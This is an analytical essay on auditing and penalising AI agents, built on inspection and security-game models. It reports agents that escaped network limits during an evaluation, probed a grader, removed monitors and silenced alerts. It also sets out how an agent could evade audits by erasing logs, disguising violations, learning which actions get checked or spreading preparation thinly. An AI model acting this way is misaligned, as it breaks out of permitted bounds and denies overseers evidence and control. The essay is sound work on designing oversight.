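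If an AI agent destroys the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the deadline for detecting it in time to limit the harm is zero. If the hospital keeps backups for 30 days, the deadline is 30 days, and an after-the-fact audit can limit the harm if the audit delay is shorter than that. Audit delay is the time between an action and the result of its audit, including any wait in a queue.

Khurdi distinguishes two kinds of irreversible harm. In the first, the software cannot undo what the agent did, such as deleting data or sending an email. In the second, the act itself is the problem. If an agent pushes through a change without the review board's approval, someone can reset the database field afterwards, but the board still never approved the change. Most harm of either kind is too small to be catastrophic.

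An overseer may still be able to deter actions whose harm it cannot undo. The deterrence condition doesn't contain the harm *L*, so a penalty that deters a violation causing $10 of harm also deters one causing $1 billion, provided the violator gains no more from it. Deterrence can still fail, for example when an agent makes a mistake, follows planted instructions, or wants the outcome more than it fears any penalty the overseer can impose.

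Let *u* be the probability that an agent attempts the catastrophic action anyway. Even if the overseer audits before execution and stops every attempt that it recognises, the expected loss is

*u*(1 − *pd*)*L*.

Deterring 99.99% of agents is more than enough to control small violations but far from enough for a catastrophic one. If *u* is one in 10,000 and *L* is $1 billion, perfect audits at a 2% rate reduce the expected loss per agent from $100,000 to $98,000, and after-the-fact audits leave it at $100,000. If that one agent in 10,000 instead commits $10 violations until it is first caught, the expected loss is 5 cents per agent.

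### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

The overseer also learns from small violations in time to correct the agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in *Low stakes alignment*. He defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may behave badly for a while in new circumstances, but its developers train it on the new cases and it adapts before the damage adds up.

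Christiano writes about training and doesn't discuss audit rates, but random audits are an obvious way to find cases to train on. Correction doesn't depend on a threat of punishment, so it works on honest mistakes as well as deliberate violations.

Formally, he wants the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to be at most of the order of ρ*m*√*T*. Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *m* is the delay, counted in decisions, before a model trained on one decision is in use. The bound doubles if the delay doubles, but grows only tenfold if the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, so the average loss per decision would shrink towards zero.

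The key quantity is ρ*m*, the most damage an agent can do before retraining takes effect. If the worst action costs $10 and retraining takes a week, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day can do at most $700,000 of damage, and far less if only a few of its actions are violations. If one action can cost $1 billion, ρ*m* is at least $1 billion however fast the developers retrain.

The bound holds for convex problems, in which the training error has a simple bowl shape, but neural networks don't have this property. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, but he has no proof.

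He also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources from people. An agent with permission to delete its audit logs would therefore be in a high-stakes setting even if none of its other actions could cost more than $10.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* treats catastrophes as a separate problem and defines a catastrophe as an event that we are "not willing to let … happen even a single time", such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He argues that traditional machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. A system that learns from its errors generally has to make an error before it can learn to avoid it.

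Sampling restrains small harms only if auditors can recognise them. Christiano describes a world in which every large change has to happen in tiny pieces, and AI systems still do enormous damage because people can't understand the individual pieces. In the detection formula, *d* is then close to zero. If auditors recognise one in a thousand of the violations they check, a 2% audit rate catches the first one after an average of 50,000 violations. At $10 each, those violations have cost $500,000.

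### When it pays to check everything

If sampling misses the single action, the overseer can audit every action before it takes effect. Let π be the probability that a given action is catastrophic, and *c* the cost of an audit, including the cost of making the agent wait. At an audit rate of *p*, the expected cost per action is *pc* for the audits plus π(1 − *pd*)*L* for the catastrophes that get through. This equals

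π*L* + *p*(*c* − *d*π*L*).

The second term falls as *p* rises if *c* is less than *d*π*L*, and grows otherwise. Universal auditing therefore pays when

*c* < *d*π*L*.

If audits are perfect and each action has a one in ten million chance of causing $1 billion in harm, the overseer should be willing to pay up to $100 to audit each action.

A 2% audit rate is never the best choice for preventing catastrophes here. Each extra audit prevents as much expected harm as the one before, so if auditing 2% of actions is worth the money, so is auditing all of them. Otherwise, even the 2% costs more than the harm it prevents. This assumes that every audit costs the same, that the overseer can't tell in advance which actions are riskier, and that π doesn't depend on *p*. An overseer that can tell should target the riskier actions, and π does depend on *p* for agents that audits can deter.

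Recent measurements give some idea of *c* and *d*. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, replayed 149 recorded agent runs on workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe, and had a language model examine each action before it would have taken effect. The auditor flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. Each run took about eight checks and 47,800 tokens (the small units of text that language models process), or roughly 5,900 tokens per check.

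The 81.5% detection rate overstates the chance of catching a single catastrophic action. Zhang and colleagues flagged a run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious", and an agent that takes only one dangerous action would never receive three suspicious verdicts. Without the three-verdict rule, the auditor flagged 61.7% of unsafe runs and 7.4% of safe ones. Some of its detections were requests that the model's provider refused to process, which the researchers counted as flags. These rates are also per run, so they only roughly approximate the rates for single actions.

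Suppose tokens cost $10 per million and resolving each false alarm takes $50 of a person's time. Auditing every action then costs about 51 cents per action, with about 6 cents for tokens and 45 cents for false alarms. At a *d* of 0.617, this prevents about $62 of expected catastrophic harm per action, over a hundred times the cost. The 150 violations of $10 each cause an average of 15 cents of harm per action. Auditing every action would prevent only about 9 cents of that, so the overseer does better with a sample.

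The weak point of this calculation is the catastrophe rate, π, which is hard to measure. An overseer would need thirty million clean audits to show that it is below one in ten million. At 10,000 actions a day, a rate of one in ten million means a catastrophe roughly every three years, so an overseer who waited to measure the rate from experience would have to let catastrophes happen first.

The overseer can make this decision without a precise estimate of the probability. At 51 cents per action, checking every action is worthwhile if the overseer thinks the probability is above about one in 1.2 billion. If the worst possible harm is $1 million, the threshold is about one in 1.2 million, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular agent is above it.

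Universal auditing doesn't make the agent safe, either. An auditor that misses 38% of violations leaves 38% of the expected loss, or about $38 per action in the billion-dollar example. Khurdi concludes from his experiments that every run should be checked at the moment the agent commits a change. The arithmetic supports this conclusion where the harm is large, but he leaves building and testing such a check to future work.

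### Catastrophes that need preparation

The argument that sampling fails depends on the catastrophe being one isolated action, but many catastrophes would need preparation. An informal note, *Low vs high stakes alignment*, describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, each harmless in itself, and suggests that counting each precondition as a harm might make the problem low-stakes again.

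If an agent takes 100 preparatory steps before a catastrophic action, and auditors would recognise each step as a violation, the overseer has 100 chances to catch it instead of one. At a 2% audit rate, the chance of catching at least one step is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the overseer can then stop the agent before the final action. In this case, random sampling works almost as well against a catastrophe as against small violations.

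The result is sensitive to *d*, though, and preparatory steps are likely to look ordinary. If audits recognise 13.6% of the preparatory steps they inspect, the chance of detection falls to 24%. If they recognise 1%, it falls to 2%, the same as for a single action that audits always recognise.

Audit results also have to arrive before the catastrophic action. Suppose the agent takes ten preparatory steps a day for ten days and acts at the end of the tenth day. With an audit delay of one day, the overseer has the results from any audits of the first 90 steps by then, and an 84% chance of having caught at least one step. With a delay of five days, it has results from only the first 50 steps and a 64% chance. If the agent completes all 100 steps and acts in a single afternoon, an overseer that needs a day per audit will get no results in time.

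Counting preconditions as violations also produces false alarms, because agents create accounts and change permissions for legitimate reasons. If 5% of the agent's ordinary actions resemble a preparatory step, a 2% sample contains about ten such actions a day, or 100 over the ten days, alongside two real preparatory steps. An auditor that looks at each action separately can't tell them apart. It has to check what came before, for example whether the agent read sensitive data shortly before opening an external connection.

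Zhang and colleagues give the auditor this kind of history. In a simulated attack, a phishing email tricks a chain of agents into trusting its sender and trying to release it from quarantine. The auditor traces the agents' change to the list of trusted senders back to the email and stops the email from getting out.

They also simulated the theft of a secret key and the destruction of a data store. Auditing every action stopped all ten attacks of each kind and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. It stopped the attacks at the harmful action itself, not during the preparation. Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but by the exact version of the rule of three, they are still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

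An agent that knows about the audits can reduce its chance of being caught by using fewer steps. With ten recognisable steps instead of 100, a 2% audit rate catches at least one only 18% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the overseer would have to audit about 26% of all actions.

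## Why a larger penalty cannot always replace more audits

An overseer that has to audit 26% of all actions to catch a careful agent will want to audit less, but it cannot always make up for fewer audits with a larger penalty. Becker's argument for rare audits and large fines works only if the fine can be as large as the overseer needs, and in practice most penalties have a limit.

Suppose the penalty is capped at 49, and the agent finds a violation with a gain of 10,000, perhaps a chance to empty an account instead of skimming from it. If the operator loses the gain when caught, deterrence requires *pd* to be at least 10,000/10,049, or about 99.5%. Even with perfect audits, the overseer would have to check 9,952 of the day's 10,000 actions. To stay at an audit rate of 2%, it would need a penalty of 490,000. With the cap at 49, an overseer whose audits recognise fewer than 99.5% of violations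 can't deter this one even by checking every action. If the operator keeps the gain, no audit rate is high enough under the cap.

### Violators who cannot pay

The most familiar limit on a penalty is the violator's wealth. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court awards. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on incentives in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. The table shows how this limit affects audits of a firm that can lose at most $1 million beyond its gain.

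| Gain from the violation | Lowest *pd* that deters if the firm loses the gain | Lowest *pd* that deters if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2% | 2% |
| $100,000 | 9.1% | 10% |
| $1 million | 50% | 100% |
| $10 million | 90.9% | none |

A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance each year of an error that would cost its customers $10 million, and a $5,000 backup system would remove the risk. The system would save customers an expected $100,000 a year. But if the operator owns only $200,000, its own expected loss is at most $2,000 a year, so it does better to skip the backup and risk bankruptcy.

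A contract can cap the penalty below the amount that would bankrupt the company. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Where the limit applies, a customer that pays $2,000 a month can recover at most $24,000, however much damage the agent caused.

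Governments may also be unwilling to use the penalties they have. In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl mentions the $745,000 fine on accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and argues that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. An AI company that supplies much of the economy could benefit from the same reluctance.

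### The same penalty for small and large violations

If small violations already draw the maximum penalty, the overseer cannot punish large ones more severely. The economist George Stigler made this point in 1970. A thief who faces the same punishment for stealing $5 as for stealing $5,000 may as well take the larger sum. Marginal deterrence is the extra deterrence that comes from punishing a worse offence more severely.

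Suppose an agent can commit a small violation with a gain of 1 or a large one with a gain of 3, the chance of catching either (*pd*) is 2%, and no penalty can exceed 110. Deterring the large violation would take a penalty of 147, so the overseer can't deter it at this audit rate. If the overseer sets the penalty for the small violation at 49, just enough to deter it, and the penalty for the large one at the maximum, the agent expects 0 from the small violation and 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 110 = 0.74 from the large one, so it commits the large one.

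If the overseer cuts the penalty for the small violation to 10, the operator expects to gain 0.78 from it and commits that one instead. An overseer that can't prevent violations altogether may therefore do best to punish small ones lightly. In this example, the overseer could also deter both violations with 66 more audits a day, which would raise the audit rate to about 2.7%. Adding enough audits to deter both is no longer an option when the gain from the large violation is hundreds of times the maximum penalty.

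Marginal deterrence also matters after the first violation. An agent that expects to be shut down for a violation it has already committed has no reason to avoid another, unless the overseer can still penalize it further or reward it for stopping.

### Heavy fines and innocent operators

False alarms are another reason to limit penalties. The earlier test, which detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of permitted actions, required about 249 audits a day at a penalty of 49. An operator that never commits a violation would still pay about 25 fines a day, totaling roughly 1,220.

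Raising the penalty to 4,999 cuts the number of audits to two or three a day. The innocent operator then pays a fine only about once every four days, but its fines still average about 1,250 a day. The heavier penalty therefore saves the overseer nearly all its audit costs without reducing the innocent operator's average loss. As the penalty grows, the innocent operator's expected loss per action approaches α*g*/(*d* − α), where α is the probability of a false alarm.

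A small operator might survive frequent fines of 49, but a single fine of 4,999 could bankrupt it. Risk-averse operators will charge more to accept such terms, and some honest ones will leave the market.

An overseer could require stronger proof before imposing ruinous penalties, but proof costs money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a break-in by AI agents in July 2026, which had left about 1,300 transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence and that its investigators still had doubts about whether the analysis was truthful.

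### Penalties for AI systems and their operators

An overseer can penalise the AI system or its operator. These two kinds of penalty change behaviour in different ways, and each has its own upper limit.

| Penalty | Whose behaviour it could change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reward in training | The model's, through training | Training has to produce violations and audits have to catch them |
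| Restricted access | The operator's; the agent also loses opportunities | The operator loses useful work as well |
| Retraining | The next version's; the current model's only if it anticipates retraining and has goals that retraining would threaten | The same conditions |
| Shutdown | The operator's; the agent's only if it anticipates shutdown and prefers to continue | Nothing remains to take away afterwards |
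| Forfeited deposit | The operator's | The size of the deposit |
| Liability | The operator's | Its assets, and limits in its contracts |
| Higher insurance premiums | The operator's | The insurer has to know how risky the agent is |

Restricting access prevents some violations even by an agent with no foresight, because it removes the opportunity to commit them. But preventing those violations gives little evidence of how the agent will behave with the access it still has.

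Insurance can weaken deterrence if the insurer pays for the harm and charges every operator the same premium. To preserve the incentive, the premium has to depend on how the agent behaves, which again requires audits.

A deposit solves part of the judgment-proof problem because the money is set aside before anything goes wrong. Networks that pay strangers for computing already use deposits, and Hua and colleagues propose them for companies that provide agents. In their proposal, a provider registers a promise that a program can check, such as that its assistant will email only people on a list. The provider also puts money in escrow, controlled by a program on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly alter. A customer who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim, and an independent verifier compares the promise with the record of the agent's actions. If the claim succeeds,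 the customer receives a fixed payout.

In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and wrongly reported one in 6.7% of the others. When the agents' software was modified to record approvals and other relevant information in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%.

How much this scheme deters violations depends on how often customers complain. If they filed a claim over every run that contained a violation, the original detection rate would deter gains of up to about 1.7 times the payout, assuming the provider also lost its gain. If they noticed only one such run in ten, the largest gain deterred would fall to about 7% of the payout. The scheme also has a marginal deterrence problem, because each promise pays out at most once per session. After the first unauthorised email,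 the provider loses nothing more under the scheme if the agent sends a hundred others before the session ends.

### When nobody is left to impose the penalty

A penalty imposed afterwards requires an overseer that can still impose it. Let *s* be the probability that it can do so after a violation. If the overseer also has to be functioning to take back the gain, the deterrence condition becomes

*pds* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

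With *g* = 1 and *F* = 49, an *s* of 10% raises the required *pd* from 2% to 20%. If *s* is below 2%, auditing everything isn't enough, and if *s* is zero, even an infinite penalty has no effect. A violation that destroys the overseer's records, or gives the agent control of the computers that would shut it down, can bring *s* close to zero. The violations with the largest gains may be of this kind.

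Penalties also deter less when little time remains to impose them. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models rival states that might agree not to race towards artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work). As the states come to believe that it is near, less time remains to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment weakens. States are very different from AI agents, but a future penalty would be similarly weak against an operator that plans to close next week.

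Agents can also interfere with oversight during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI have removed a monitor or silenced its alerts during such work. A pre-execution audit avoids part of the problem because it can stop an action while the overseer is still in control, but it has to cover the action that would disable the overseer.

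### Agents that conceal violations

So far the detection probability *d* has been a fixed property of the audit, but an agent that can edit logs or disguise its commands has some control over *d*. Gans and Holden (2026) study this case in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They start from older economic work on offenders who spend effort to avoid detection, particularly Malik (1990).

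The model has two players, an agent and a provider that also oversees it. The provider commits to the probability of each kind of audit or scoring, and chooses the scale of the penalties and the agent's training objective. The agent understands these rules and chooses an authorised or unauthorised action. If the action is unauthorised, the agent also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it. The provider then acts on whatever evidence is left.

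The provider wants rules that work for every type of agent. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a related problem in which the designer of the incentives doesn't know what an AI agent wants or can do. In their framework, agents can hide abilities they have but can't fake ones they lack.

A numerical example shows why concealment matters. An agent has a gain of 1 from a violation, which it keeps, and the penalty is 49. It can act openly, in which case an audit recognises the violation 90% of the time. It can spend 0.4 on disguising the violation, which reduces *d* to 30%, or 0.8 on erasing the evidence completely. Its expected payoffs at three audit rates are:

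| Audit rate | Violate openly | Disguise it | Erase the evidence | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.56** | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.12 | **0.31** | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 4% | −0.76 | 0.01 | **0.20** | 0% |

The agent chooses the option in bold. As the audit rate rises from 1% to 4%, the agent hides the violation more thoroughly, and the overseer's chance of catching it falls to zero. Another type of agent, one that cannot conceal anything, would stop violating once the audit rate reached about 2.3%. An overseer who saw the number of catches fall might think the audits had deterred both types.

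Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters misconduct but leads agents that still break the rules to conceal more. They also show that, as a result, the chance of catching these agents can fall and the harm they do to third parties can rise. For example, an agent might wipe a log that other customers rely on.

Their condition for deterrence extends the simple one from inspection games. If *k* is what a given method of concealment costs the agent and *d* is the detection probability that remains, the audit rate has to satisfy

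*p* ≥ (*g* − *k*)/(*dF*)

for every method available to it. In the example, open violation requires an audit rate of 2.3% and disguise requires 4.1%. Ten times the penalty would reduce both figures by a factor of ten. Erasure leaves *d* at zero and the agent still 0.2 ahead, so no audit rate or penalty can satisfy the condition. If erasure cost 1.2 instead of 0.8, the agent wouldn't bother with it, and an audit rate of 4.1% would be enough.

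Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider can raise the penalty as high as necessary. A penalty that only takes away the task's reward doesn't meet the last condition.

When an agent can easily erase the evidence, the provider has to change something other than the penalty. It can protect the evidence, reduce the gain from a violation, or make concealment harder. The deposit scheme helps protect the evidence by having the recording software regularly give the customer a signed fingerprint of the log, which makes later changes detectable. If the provider doesn't produce a matching log within three days of a claim, the verifier rules against it, so losing the evidence costs the provider as much as a proven violation. However,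 Hua and colleagues assume that the agent can't bypass the recording.

### Can the provider make the penalty as large as it likes?

Gans and Holden claim that AI removes the usual limits on punishment. A person can lose only what they own and may demand compensation for taking a risk. An AI provider writes the agent's training objective, so it can set a penalty of any size for a violation without having to compensate the agent for the risk.

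In practice, a larger penalty may not make up for fewer audits. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how the agent ranks its actions. Many training methods rescale or clip rewards, which can remove much of the difference between a large penalty and an enormous one. A model in training also has to encounter the penalty, or learn about it in some other way, before it can respond to it. At an audit rate of one in 10,000, a model that commits 1,000 violations during training has about a 90% chance of never being audited for any of them. If that happens and the model learns only from its rewards, it would learn that violations earn more reward, whereas a rational agent that already knew the rules would take the penalty into account.

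An AI agent may also lose very little by concealing evidence. Falsifying records takes a person time and causes them stress, but an agent uses the provider's computing power, and Gans and Holden note that this need not count against the agent's own objective. In their model, an agent that can erase all the evidence at no loss to itself cannot be deterred if it has something to gain. Keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach therefore seems more important than increasing the penalty.

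Penalties can also come through randomised scoring. Suppose an honest solution scores 6 under either of two graders. A shortcut that exploits a flaw scores 10 under the first grader and 2 under the second, after subtracting for the effort of hiding it. If the provider uses the first grader 90% of the time, the shortcut averages 9.2, and an agent that maximises only its average score will take it.

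An agent that sufficiently dislikes variation in its score will prefer the certain 6. But if the shortcut scored 7 under the second grader, it would beat the honest solution under both graders, and no amount of caution would deter the agent from taking it. Gans and Holden prove that some finite sensitivity to risk deters a shortcut exactly when the shortcut scores worse than honest work under the grader that would expose it. The same sensitivity can make an agent that still takes the shortcut conceal it more. They also warn that randomised scoring can equalise measured performance while real performance stays unequal.

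### Keeping the draw secret

An agent that knows an action will be audited can behave well on that action and misbehave on the rest. Let μ₁ be the violation rate among audited actions and μ₀ the rate among the others. The overseer sees only the audited actions, so its sample estimates μ₁, while the true rate is *p*μ₁ + (1 − *p*)μ₀. The sample therefore understates the true rate by

(1 − *p*)(μ₀ − μ₁).

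If the agent can't tell which actions the overseer will audit, μ₀ and μ₁ are equal and the error is zero on average. Suppose instead that the agent always knows which actions will be audited, and violates in 5% of the unaudited ones and none of the audited ones. Out of 10,000 actions with a 2% audit rate, it commits about 490 violations, and none of the 200 audits finds one. The rule of three would put the violation rate below 1.5%, but the actual rate is about 4.9%.

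Partial knowledge also biases the sample. If the agent recognises half of the audits in time, the overseer finds violations in 2.5% of the actions it checks, about half the true rate. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In laboratory experiments, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (*Blindfold*, 2026) found that advance knowledge of audits can make a language-model agent's measured violation rate misleadingly low, and that keeping the draw secret can correct this.

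Advance knowledge undermines deterrence too. Suppose the agent can pay *r* to find out whether an action will be audited. It then violates only when no audit is coming, and its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*g* − *r*. To make this unprofitable, the overseer needs

*p* ≥ 1 − *r*/*g*.

A larger penalty does not deter an agent that knows which actions will be audited, because the agent violates only when it won't be audited and is never penalized. If finding out uses up half of what the agent would gain from a violation, the overseer has to audit at least 50% of actions. If finding out uses up a tenth of the gain, the minimum is 90%. Gans and Holden prove a general result of this kind and conclude that rare audits with severe penalties, the approach that follows from Becker's argument, are the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates which actions will be audited.

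The simplest way to protect an after-the-fact audit is to draw the sample only after the action has taken effect. A pre-execution audit can't wait that long, so the overseer has to hide the decision from the agent. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers a related form of secrecy, in which the overseer hides whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned agent may then reveal itself during a test, or behave well on a real task because it could be a test.

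### Tasks with no honest solution

The agents in the July 2026 break-in were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. Their task was to exploit particular software weaknesses and submit the secret strings they found. Instead, they escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means. They expected the grader to check how they had obtained the answers and searched for ways to defeat that check, but OpenAI's grader did not include one.

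Gans and Holden argue that the evaluation gave agents no reason to stop. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader rewarded only a correct answer, so an agent that gave up got no reward. The worst penalty the agents anticipated was disqualification, and a disqualified agent would lose at most the reward for the task.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an unauthorised attempt has a 90% chance of obtaining it. An audit catches the attempt with probability *pd*, and a caught agent loses only the reward, so the expected reward from trying is 0.9 × (1 − *pd*). This is 0.45 when *pd* is 50% and 0.009 when it is 99%, both better than the zero from stopping. In terms of the deterrence condition, the agent loses its gain but the additional penalty *F* is zero, so the required detection probability is 100%.

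Credit for stopping changes the comparison. If the agent earns *C* for reporting that it can't find an authorised solution, it prefers to stop when

*C* ≥ 0.9 × (1 − *pd*) − *pdF*.

With a *pd* of 2% and no additional penalty, *C*, the reward for stopping, has to be at least 0.88, almost the full reward. An agent offered that much would stop even on tasks it could solve honestly. For example, it would give up immediately on a task where honest work has a 60% chance of success.

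With a moderate penalty, a smaller credit is enough. If *F* is 20, an unauthorised attempt is worth 0.48 to the agent. A credit of 0.5 for stopping then makes the agent prefer honest work when that has a 60% chance of success, and stopping when honest work has no chance. Neither this penalty nor this credit would have worked alone in this example, and without any credit the penalty would have to reach about 44. A provider would need to test any particular credit, because it doesn't know these success rates precisely and they vary between tasks.

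Credit for stopping also discourages concealment. It makes a violation less attractive relative to stopping, so the agent has less reason to spend resources on hiding one. Gans and Holden cite Nussim and Tabbach, who found that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and efforts to avoid detection.

The provider also wants an agent that has already broken in somewhere to disclose this and stop. Suppose the agent gains 2 from the break-in, keeps that gain even if it confesses, and faces a 2% risk of a fine of 49 if it stays silent. The expected fine for silence is 0.98, so the agent will confess only if the fine for confessing is lower than that. But a fine that low lets the agent break in, confess and still make a net gain.

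Leniency can't solve this, because deterring the break-in and encouraging disclosure require different fines. Gans and Holden propose a separate penalty for continuing after the break-in. If that penalty is 110, the expected penalty for staying silent is 2.2. A fine of 2.1 for confessing is then high enough to deter the break-in and low enough to encourage disclosure. This again assumes that the agent can't easily continue without leaving evidence.

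Gans and Holden conclude that the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw were at fault in the July incident, because the evidence of the main violation survived attempts to alter it. Some agents thought they had already been disqualified and had nothing more to lose. The grader was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. The explanation is plausible, but Gans and Holden fitted it to one incident after the fact, and nobody has rerun the evaluation with a different penalty to see whether the agents would behave better.

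OpenAI could also have told the agents that the grader didn't check how they got their answers, which would have given them less reason to attack other systems. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) points out that this amounts to announcing that cheating will go undetected. Its analysis favours raising the agents' perceived risk of detection instead, for example by planting fake data that alerts defenders when an intruder uses it.

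### Firms that hide problems or change them

Gans and Holden's agent chooses to misbehave, but many operators will first discover a problem they didn't intend, such as an agent that has been leaking data. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models this situation. A problem appears at a random time and only the firm sees it. The firm can report it, fix it quietly, or spend money to deceive the auditor, as Volkswagen did when it developed software to evade emissions tests.

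The overseer can penalise a firm it catches hiding a problem, and can also pay part of the repair bill for a firm that reports one. Suppose the repair costs $100,000 and the firm can deceive the auditor perfectly for $30,000. The firm would choose deception if reporting cost it more than $30,000, so the overseer has to cover at least $70,000 of the repair. A heavier penalty doesn't change this, because the deception always works. This is Malik's earlier point that a high penalty can encourage evasion.

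The best policy in this case runs in cycles. The firm's share of the repair bill starts low and rises the longer the firm goes without reporting a problem. When the share reaches the cost of evasion, the overseer waits a random time and then audits. If the audit finds nothing, the share returns to its lowest level and a new cycle begins.

Wang and colleagues find that the overseer should audit on a fixed schedule rather than at random if evasion is costly and unreliable enough and the firm can't afford the repair on its own. They also find that as evasion becomes less effective, the overseer should audit more often at first and then less often. In both their model and Gans and Holden's, concealment limits what penalties can achieve, but the models suit different cases. Paying firms to report problems makes sense when the problems are accidental, but an operator that can create problems on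 purpose might do so to collect the subsidy.

An operator may also respond to a penalty by changing the violation just enough that the overseer has to detect it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and penalises the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign its conduct into a modified violation. Because penalties are limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning.

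For example, suppose a violation earns the firm $1,000 a day, each detection brings a $10,000 fine, a redesign costs $5,000, and the firm keeps what it earned before detection. If detection takes less than 10 days on average, even the first violation loses money. If it takes between 10 and 15 days, the first violation is profitable but a redesign isn't, so the firm stops after the regulator first catches it. If it takes more than 15 days, a redesign is also profitable, so the firm redesigns each time it is caught.

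Cutting the average detection time from 60 days to 20 would triple the number of cases, from about six a year to 18, but the firm would still do harm every day. Cutting it to 12 days would end the harm after the first detection. Jin and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. Investment in AI monitoring below this threshold can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, and the threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper.

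Detecting more violations is also of limited use if people must confirm each alarm and can't review them all. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, 150 of them violations, and an automated monitor flags 80% of the violations and 5% of everything else. That produces about 612 alarms, 120 of them real. Reviewers who can check 200 alarms a day, chosen at random, will confirm about 39 violations. Raising the monitor's detection rate to 95% increases that to about 45. Keeping the detection rate at 80% but cutting the false-positive rate to 1% increases it to about 110, with the same reviewers and no change in the penalty.

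## Spending a limited audit budget where the stakes are highest

Reviewers who can check only 200 actions a day can check some kinds of action more often than others. A uniform 2% random sample misses a catastrophic action 98% of the time, the same rate as for a trivial one. The main answer from game theory is to audit more often where a violation would do more damage. However, an agent or operator that knows where the audits go can commit its violations somewhere else.

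### Two targets and one audit

An inspection game with commitment becomes a Stackelberg security game when the overseer must also choose where to inspect. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm moves first. A defender has several targets and too few resources to protect them all, so it commits to protecting each with some probability. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which targets are actually protected, and then attacks one.

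Suppose an agent can make payments and edit files, and the overseer has time to audit only one of the two before execution. The agent gains 5 from a payment violation that escapes audit, or 1 from a file violation that does. If an audit catches the violation, the agent gains nothing and incurs a penalty of 1. The overseer loses 100 if it misses a payment violation, 10 if it misses a file violation, and nothing if it stops the violation.

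Let *x* be the probability that the overseer audits payments, and 1 − *x* the probability that it audits files. The violator expects 5(1 − *x*) − *x*, or 5 − 6*x*, from a payment violation, and *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1, from a file violation. These are equal when *x* is 75%.

| Chance of auditing payments | Violator's payoff in payments | Violator's payoff in files | Violator's choice | Overseer's expected loss |
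|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | Payments | 50 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | Payments | 30 |
| Just over 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Files | 7.5 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 | Files | 10 |

The overseer does best by auditing payments just over 75% of the time. If it always audited payments, every file violation would succeed.

The 75% figure depends only on the violator's payoffs. If the harms were reversed, with 100 at stake in files and 10 in payments, the overseer should audit payments slightly less than 75% of the time. The violator would then choose payments, and the expected loss would be about 2.5. This policy is fragile, because at 76% the violator would switch to files and the expected loss would jump to 76.

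A wrong estimate of the gain also matters with the original harms. If a payment violation is worth 6 to the violator instead of 5, the violator still prefers payments when the overseer audits them 75% of the time, and the expected loss is 25 instead of 7.5. Auditing payments 80% of the time would hold the loss to 8 in either case, so an overseer that is unsure of the gain should choose 80%, even though the loss is slightly higher than 7.5 if the gain is 5.

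In this example the overseer can only redirect the violator. Deterring violations altogether would require an audit rate of at least *g*/(*g* + *F*) on each target, which is 83% for payments and 50% for files, and one audit can't provide both. Raising the penalty to 3 lowers the required rates to 62.5% and 25%, which one audit can provide.

An agent that makes honest mistakes doesn't switch targets in response to audits. If mistakes were equally likely in payments and files, the overseer should always audit payments, which would cut the average loss per mistake to 5, compared with 16.25 at the 75% rate. The overseer therefore needs some idea of whether it faces mistakes or deliberate violations to choose the best rates.

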